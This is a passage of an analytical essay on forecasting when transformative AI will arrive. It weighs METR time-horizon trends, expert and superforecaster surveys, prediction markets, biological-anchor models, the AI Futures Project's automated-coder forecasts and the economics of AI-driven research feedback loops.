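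Trend data can also count against short timelines. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two to four hours. A few months earlier, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had argued that METR's original study was little help in predicting when AI would replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

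### From the trend to an arrival date

The wager on short timelines is about when transformative AI will arrive, and the rate of progress on software tasks does not settle that, partly because the growth might stop. Many things that grow exponentially at first follow a logistic curve, which later levels off. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means that the early part of the curve cannot rule out a ceiling.

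If the horizon followed a logistic curve that levels off at 100 hours, it would never reach a work-month. At 12 hours, or 12% of the ceiling, it would be 12% below pure exponential growth. That is less than a fifth of a doubling, far too little to detect when the error is about one doubling. There is no particular reason to expect a ceiling at 100 hours, but a horizon of 12 hours is equally compatible with a ceiling there and with none.

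An AI that completes half of all month-long tasks would still need someone to find and fix the half it failed. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rates as the 50% horizon, it will reach a work-month in late 2027 or late 2029, instead of early 2027 or early 2028. Some other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would double the 80% figure, which would bring both of the 80% horizon's dates forward by between three and seven months.

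METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Real projects depend on earlier conversations, other people and goals that may change, and often no program can check whether the result is good. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

Naam thinks data from inside AI companies now show how large the gap is. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons based on Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's method was bound to produce some gap, because its contractors start each task without context, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

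If the gap stayed the same size, it would only cause a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at METR's fastest rate and under three years at its slowest. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. In September 2026 he thought the first figures OpenAI released showed a flat trend, and he now finds that its 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

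OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, at first seems to contradict him. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But both accounts can be right. The last two rows of this table come from putting METR's success curve through each month's two figures, with the tasks placed at the geometric middle of each range:

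| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The estimates are rough because two points barely determine a curve and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the table. The mix of work that researchers hand over may also have changed. Still, the agents could have become much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable at easy ones.

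How much this limits them depends on how easily people can catch mistakes. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, and that more research activity does not prove that science is moving faster. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported the same gap outside the AI companies in September 2026, finding that AI had greatly increased coding but had increased software releases much less.

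All this weakens the link between the rate of progress and the date of arrival, and a weaker link reduces the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the four-month rate has an 80% chance of being correct if timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long, with the seven-month rate correct otherwise. Taking the ratio of 5 between the rates at face value, the measurements favour short timelines by

(0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1) = 4.2 / 2.6 ≈ 1.6

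In the earlier example, someone with a 25% credence in short timelines needed a ratio above 2 to change strategy. A ratio of 1.6 raises their credence to 35%, short of the 40% break-even point. Someone who sees a closer link, with chances of 95% and 20%, gets a ratio of 2.7 and a credence of 47%, and should switch to the short-timelines strategy. These two people can agree about every point on METR's graph but disagree about how likely fast progress on tests would be if the arrival were late. Models that derive an arrival date from these trends have to make some assumption about that likelihood.

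## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and prediction platforms

Someone who cannot tell what the trends imply about the date of transformative AI can ask what other people expect. An aggregate forecast combines many people's answers into one, usually by taking the mean or the median (the middle answer when all are sorted).

An aggregate forecast is evidence if the forecasters know something the reader doesn't and their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose that each of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, the early guesses largely offset the late ones, and the average is typically wrong by only 10/√100 = 1 year. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

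**10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100) years**

With a correlation of 0.25, that is about five years, and adding a million forecasters would hardly reduce it, because people who share a mistaken assumption err in the same direction.

To count as evidence, the forecasters' answers must also depend on how close AI really is. If researchers in every decade say it is 20 years away, hearing them say so again has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the odds of short timelines against long ones.

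### A panel, a survey and a platform

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes more than 300 experts, among them AI scientists, economists and people from industry. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

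Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Institute asked them how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

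The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of AGI at 80%. The Institute then asked when AGI would arrive if it ever did, and the medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying one median by another.

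AI Impacts, a research group, surveys many more researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the fourth survey in the series, which came out in September 2026. The group invited almost 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

The survey asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will have a 50% chance of existing. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But researchers gave the latest answers in December 2024, before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it was drawn from.

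Metaculus, an online platform, lets people revise their forecasts at any time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, nearly 2,000 people have forecast on its AGI question, and in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median forecast was 50 years away. However, both of the February 2026 dates were two years later than those forecast a year earlier.

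Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI", a lower standard. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives medians of February 2028 for that question and July 2033 for the stronger one. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The median had become six months later for the easier milestone and nine months earlier for the harder one, so forecasters had not simply become more or less optimistic about AI.

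### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Researchers put it more than half a century later:

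| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey's definition of full automation requires only that the machines could be built, whereas *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that full automation also requires economic deployment. Respondents may have read deployment into the definition anyway, or they may have thought of particular jobs and noticed obstacles they had missed when asked about "every task". Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, neither date can be treated as what AI researchers believe.

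Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers to both questions and got a median of 2073. He also found that answers depended on whether respondents were asked for a number of years or a probability. Those asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 20, while those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

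The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey run by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas published researchers gave 2042 for nearly the same definition. Most respondents had come through the site's newsletter and social media posts, so they probably already took rapid progress seriously.

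Some researchers think the event has already happened if it is defined more loosely. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. These figures are shares of a small sample rather than probabilities, but they show why a forecast date means little unless the event is defined.

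A figure that looks like a probability may not be one. In its early rounds, LEAP reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A critic pointed out that panellists had to divide their answers among three scenarios by which would fit best, so a high figure for one did not mean its details were likely to come true. The Institute agreed to correct the report. The critic also noticed that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so someone certain that the rapid scenario would lose the vote could still have answered 23%.

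### The chance of early arrival

The panel's median of 2050 isn't enough to prove that preparing for early AI is a mistake, because forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities for much earlier dates. If a forecaster's distribution is bell-shaped, with a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of five years, AI has a 0.3% chance of arriving by 2036. With a standard deviation of 25 years, the chance is 29%.

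The wager depends on the probability of early arrival, and several forecasts provide one:

| Forecasters | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI by 2039 | about 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Impact at least on the scale of agriculture by 2040 | 35% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI by 2029 | 25% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI by 2033 | 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task within 10 years | median 10%, mean 18% |
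| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation within 10 years | median 0%, mean 6% |

The first row multiplies the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 by the experts' 25% chance that, if it comes, it comes by 2039. The second is from a question in the same survey about Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% probability to level 9, the level of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. AI could have such an effect without outperforming the best professionals in every office job. Someone preparing for transformative AI may care more about its effect than about whether it meets the definition of AGI.

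In 2025, the Institute and METR surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that they gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much bolder, giving a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

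With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, the short-timelines strategy needs a credence above 40%, and only Metaculus's figure for 2033 is that high. If the strategy keeps more of its value when AI comes late, the break-even credence falls to about 14%. The LEAP experts' 20% is then high enough, provided the strategy would still work if AI arrived as late as 2039. If the strategy works only when AI arrives by 2029, the probability that AI arrives in the following decade doesn't count towards the break-even credence.

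The researchers' mean forecast for every task, 18%, is above that 14% threshold, but their median, 10%, is below it. About 15% of respondents gave high-level machine intelligence at least a 50% chance within ten years. Their answers raise the mean, but the median would have been the same if they had all said 11%.

Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, because weighting each probability by the chance that it is right and adding the results gives the mean. But the mean barely distinguishes a low probability from an extremely low one. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters say 1% and 10%. If the first changes her answer to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common way of combining forecasts, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

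That method gives extreme answers a lot of weight, but a single forecast of zero reduces the aggregate to zero. It was unusable on the survey because so many fitted probabilities were indistinguishable from zero or one. Adamczewski chose the median, with very low confidence that it improved on the mean. For a wager, the mean seems better, because a minority who expect AI soon might be right, and their forecasts can have no effect on the median.

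### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, but many people have made forecasts about AI that events have since tested. In 2022, the Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. On AI, both groups expected too little:

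| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results favour the experts over the superforecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratio would be about 65, the product of the four ratios between the columns. They were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models produced all of them. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is between 2 and 4.

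The climate forecasts are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50, and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about all these technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply be hopeful about the technologies they study.

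Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat an algorithm that simply extended current trends.

More recent forecasts about AI have also been too low. Late in 2025, LEAP asked for predictions of the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

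That score came from a set of only 15 problems. The top four earlier models had each solved just one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, but AI models had already solved three of those. The forecast was too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The horizon reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. At the slowest of METR's doubling times, 196.5 days, the horizon would have risen from 1.5 hours to eight by August 2027. Unless the experts had good reason to expect a slowdown, they were again giving too little weight to the trend.

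Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the predictions of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey with results at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
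| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. The forecasters as a group expected AI much sooner than most researchers did. Within the group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference was not statistically significant. This weakens the case for treating the group's good record as evidence for early dates.

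### From missed benchmarks to missed dates

Experts' repeated underestimates of benchmark progress would imply that 2050 is also too late only if their dates depend mainly on how fast they expect benchmark scores to rise. Epoch AI points out that people can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think benchmarks measure only part of what AGI requires. How much benchmarks measure is one of the main disagreements between the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

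Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster expects AI to need eight years to master the benchmarks and another 16 to become reliable and learn what the benchmarks leave out, which puts her date at 2050. If AI then masters the benchmarks twice as fast as she expected, she should move her date four years earlier, to 2046. If all 24 years had depended on benchmark progress, correcting the same mistake would have moved her date to 2038.

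A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks facing humanity by 2100. Those beliefs concerned danger, not the date of AGI, so this is only indirect evidence about whose timelines to trust. The tournament included one forecast about the early arrival of AGI that will resolve soon. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

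The revenue forecast is harder for a sceptic about benchmarks to dismiss, because it concerns what customers will pay for. Forecasters guessed too low partly because they started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct figure would have produced $19.2 billion, well short of the $30.4 billion the companies reached. So people who expected transformative AI soon still underestimated how quickly customers would start paying for AI. That is some reason to move late dates for transformative AI earlier, though $30 billion is a tiny fraction of what the world pays for human labour.

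## Models that derive an arrival date

Someone who builds a model has to write down their reasons for a date as assumptions, whereas a survey respondent can answer "2050" without giving any. Other people can then change an assumption and see how far the date moves. The simplest models assume almost nothing about AI, while the most detailed simulate AI systems doing the research that produces their successors.

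### Dates from near-ignorance

A person who knows nothing about AI might apply the Principle of Indifference to dates. As with rival gods, the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose that it is the start of 2027 and she is sure only that transformative AI will arrive within 100 years:

| How she divides the time | Chance before 2030 | Chance before 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, or later | 50% | at least 50% |
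| Ten equal decades | 3% | 10% |
| Equal steps in the logarithm of the wait, from one year to 100 | 24% | 50% |

In the last row, a wait of one to ten years is as likely as a wait of ten to 100. If she sets the shortest possible wait at one month instead of one year, the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from 24% to 51%. The break-even credence in the earlier example was 40%, so she could justify either strategy by changing this assumption, without learning anything about AI.

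The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, uses one piece of evidence, which is that nobody has succeeded yet. Count each year since 1956, when AI became a named field of research, as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Assume at the outset that every value of that chance between zero and one is equally likely. After *n* failures, the next trial has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of failing too. Multiply these probabilities over the next *m* years, and most of the terms cancel:

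**p(no success in the next *m* years) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)**

After seventy years without success, the calculated probability of no success in the next ten years is (70 + 1)/(70 + 10 + 1) = 88%, which leaves a 12% probability of success.

The rule gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956, with no failures to count, it would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the repeated trials but starts from a much lower chance of success. If that first-trial probability is *f*, the simplest version of the amended rule is

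**p(no success in the next *m* years) = (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)**

Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule again, and a 12% chance of success in the next ten years. That chance falls to 5.6% if *f* is 1 in 100, and to 0.9% if *f* is 1 in 1,000.

Davidson also tried counting researcher-years, or the computing power used to develop AI, instead of calendar years. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

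The choice of trial matters because research has grown so quickly. If the next decade contains as many researcher-years as the whole period since 1956, Laplace's rule gives a chance of nearly 50% instead of 12%. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar point by counting the people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, about half of them live within one doubling time of AI's arrival, so a randomly chosen person in the group should expect it soon. This is another instance of the problem of multiple partitions, since it counts people instead of years.

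On *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Davidson's method, another commenter objects that AI research never had a clear "first trial" and calls the resulting prior "useless". That seems too harsh, because the method was meant to supply a starting credence, before considering how AI is progressing. Someone who starts at 8% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 7.7 to pass the 40% break-even point. Starting at 18% reduces this to 3, and starting at 1% raises it to 66. We can therefore use Davidson's range to estimate how strong the other evidence has to be, but not to tell whether that evidence exists.

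### Biological anchors

An older approach estimates when computers will be powerful enough to match the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used similar reasoning around 2000, expected it in the late 2020s. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the approach with a surprisingly good track record, although the only one of these dates that has passed, Moravec's 2010, was wrong.

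Ajeya Cotra turned the idea into a detailed model in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a brain, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, and how much computing power a developer could afford each year. In her model, transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's, becomes possible when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Her median estimate for that date was about 2050.

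Suppose the computation required is a million times what anyone can afford, and the affordable amount grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. The gap closes in 7.8 years if better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, and in 5.3 years if they cut it to a third every year.

Cotra had assumed roughly the slower rate, a halving every two or three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites later estimates that algorithms for the main phase of training become about three times as efficient each year, and one estimate of ten times a year for the whole training process. It also cites growth of four to five times a year in training compute. In 2022 Cotra listed several reasons for shortening her timelines and moved her median to about 2040.

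Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom, but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That is too strong as a description of expert opinion, since in 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel still said 2050. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating the compute required, and that Cotra got this badly wrong. It also sides with Yudkowsky in an older dispute about whether someone who doesn't know how AI will work learns anything by averaging several plausible guesses.

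Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so nobody knows how much compute it requires. But over the past six years, the gap between available and required compute has closed faster than the report predicted. Two later models kept the comparison with the brain but added the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040, but with recent data it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034.

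### The horizon an automated coder needs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems take over their own development within a few years. The group replaced the scenario's timelines model that December. The new model bases its requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain, and its first milestone is the automated coder. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

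To estimate when that milestone will arrive, a forecaster has to choose the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need and the curve the horizon will follow. Kokotajlo has asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The curve can be exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. The Project prefers a superexponential curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would require the horizon to become infinite at some point.

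A simplified version shows what these choices do. Start with Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, and assume that the next doubling takes four months:

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | June 2028 | November 2027 |
| One working year | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three working years | March 2030 | July 2028 |
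| 100 working years | November 2031 | November 2028 |

In the right-hand column, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many of them take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029 and passes every finite requirement before then. The arrival date here hardly depends on the required horizon, which nobody knows, or on the present horizon. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks in February 2026 would reach tasks that take a working year in 36 months, compared with 27 months for Opus 4.6.

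The original *AI 2027* model relied on a curve of this type, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the model in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal maintains that most of the objections also apply to a revised version that Eli Lifland had released earlier that month. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, says the critique's main target is the curve's "unjustified weirdness". Its writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code.

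The forecasters replied that theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views on how closely a model must match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes asks for too much.

Past data don't settle whether the doubling is steady or accelerating. METR's 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 35 months. Projected back from 2026, the accelerating curve in the table implies that this rise took 48 months, while steady four-month doubling implies 30, which is closer to the actual 35. If we use METR's lowest adjusted figure for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, the accelerating curve implies 38 months and steady doubling 25, so the accelerating curve fits better.

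Kokotajlo has reported how much the choice affects his own forecast. In December 2025, his median for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2029. Switching to exponential growth, and changing nothing else, moved it to 2034. Assuming exponential growth with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The full model also includes the help AI gives researchers. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, AI develops what the Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence or a limit such as a shortage of compute.

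In the *AI 2027* model, if AI made research twice as fast, software improved twice as fast from then on. This was a mistake, because improvements usually get harder to find. Doubling research effort speeds up progress at first, but the rate falls back as each further improvement takes more work than the one before. The old model also had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between the present and full automation.

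Correcting these faults and a few others moved the median-parameter date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone, from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change to the *AI 2027* model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |
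| New values for other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The group acknowledged that the improvements to its model had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had. The critics therefore had good reason to distrust the original date, and Lifland had distrusted it too. Lifland's result from the old model was December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

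Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had added METR's revised measurements and several new AI models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

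In the simplified calculation with steady doubling, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by 18 months, and cutting the required horizon to one year brings the date forward by another 6. With accelerating growth, the two effects are 11 months and 2. The faster doubling time therefore probably accounts for most of the shift, which would also explain why Lifland's date moved about as far even though the update doesn't report that he cut the required horizon. The doubling time is based on measurements, whereas the required horizon is a judgement about what a program nobody has seen yet, one that can work alone for a year, would be able to do.

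### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026, AI Futures Project was saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other ways of estimating when coding would be automated, and now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

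Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and expects an automated coder at an uplift of 20. He assumes that the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles every five months. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

The endpoint is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting point is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 1.04 gives an arrival date of April 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

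The growth rate also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they are only loosely comparable. Taken literally, the increase implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose five months after allowing for an unusually strong new model and for colleagues' views that progress was slower.

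The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since he chose the parameters before seeing the results. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group admits it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views. Its overall forecasts became only slightly earlier, and AI Futures Project published no newer ones between then and 2 October.

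METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and gives a somewhat later date for a different milestone. Its median for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The note concludes that present trends would still lead to extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if coding were never fully automated and AI never acquired superhuman research taste. Rejecting those two assumptions therefore does not refute the case for arrival within a decade.

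### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The fastest scenarios depend on AI improving AI research, which produces better AI, which improves research again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, gives the condition under which this loop would make progress accelerate even if companies stopped adding staff and compute. Three quantities multiplied together have to exceed one:

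**return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1**

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff, experiments and the AI used for research. Cunningham and his colleagues treat both as tripling each year, so the ratio is 1. The third is about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch's index. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means that one additional point on the index, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

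They estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. If uplift has since reached the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, each point has raised uplift by about ln(4)/16, or 9%. They think 4 is very probably too high. On this evidence, the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they expect it is getting stronger.

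The verdict is sensitive to the first quantity. The paper lists several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes with each if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

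With a tenfold yearly gain, the estimated 9% would already be enough. If the true uplift is 2 instead of 4, each point is worth only 4%, and the loop falls short in every row. The estimates also measure different things, since the tenfold figure covers the whole process of building a model and the other two cover only its first phase. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

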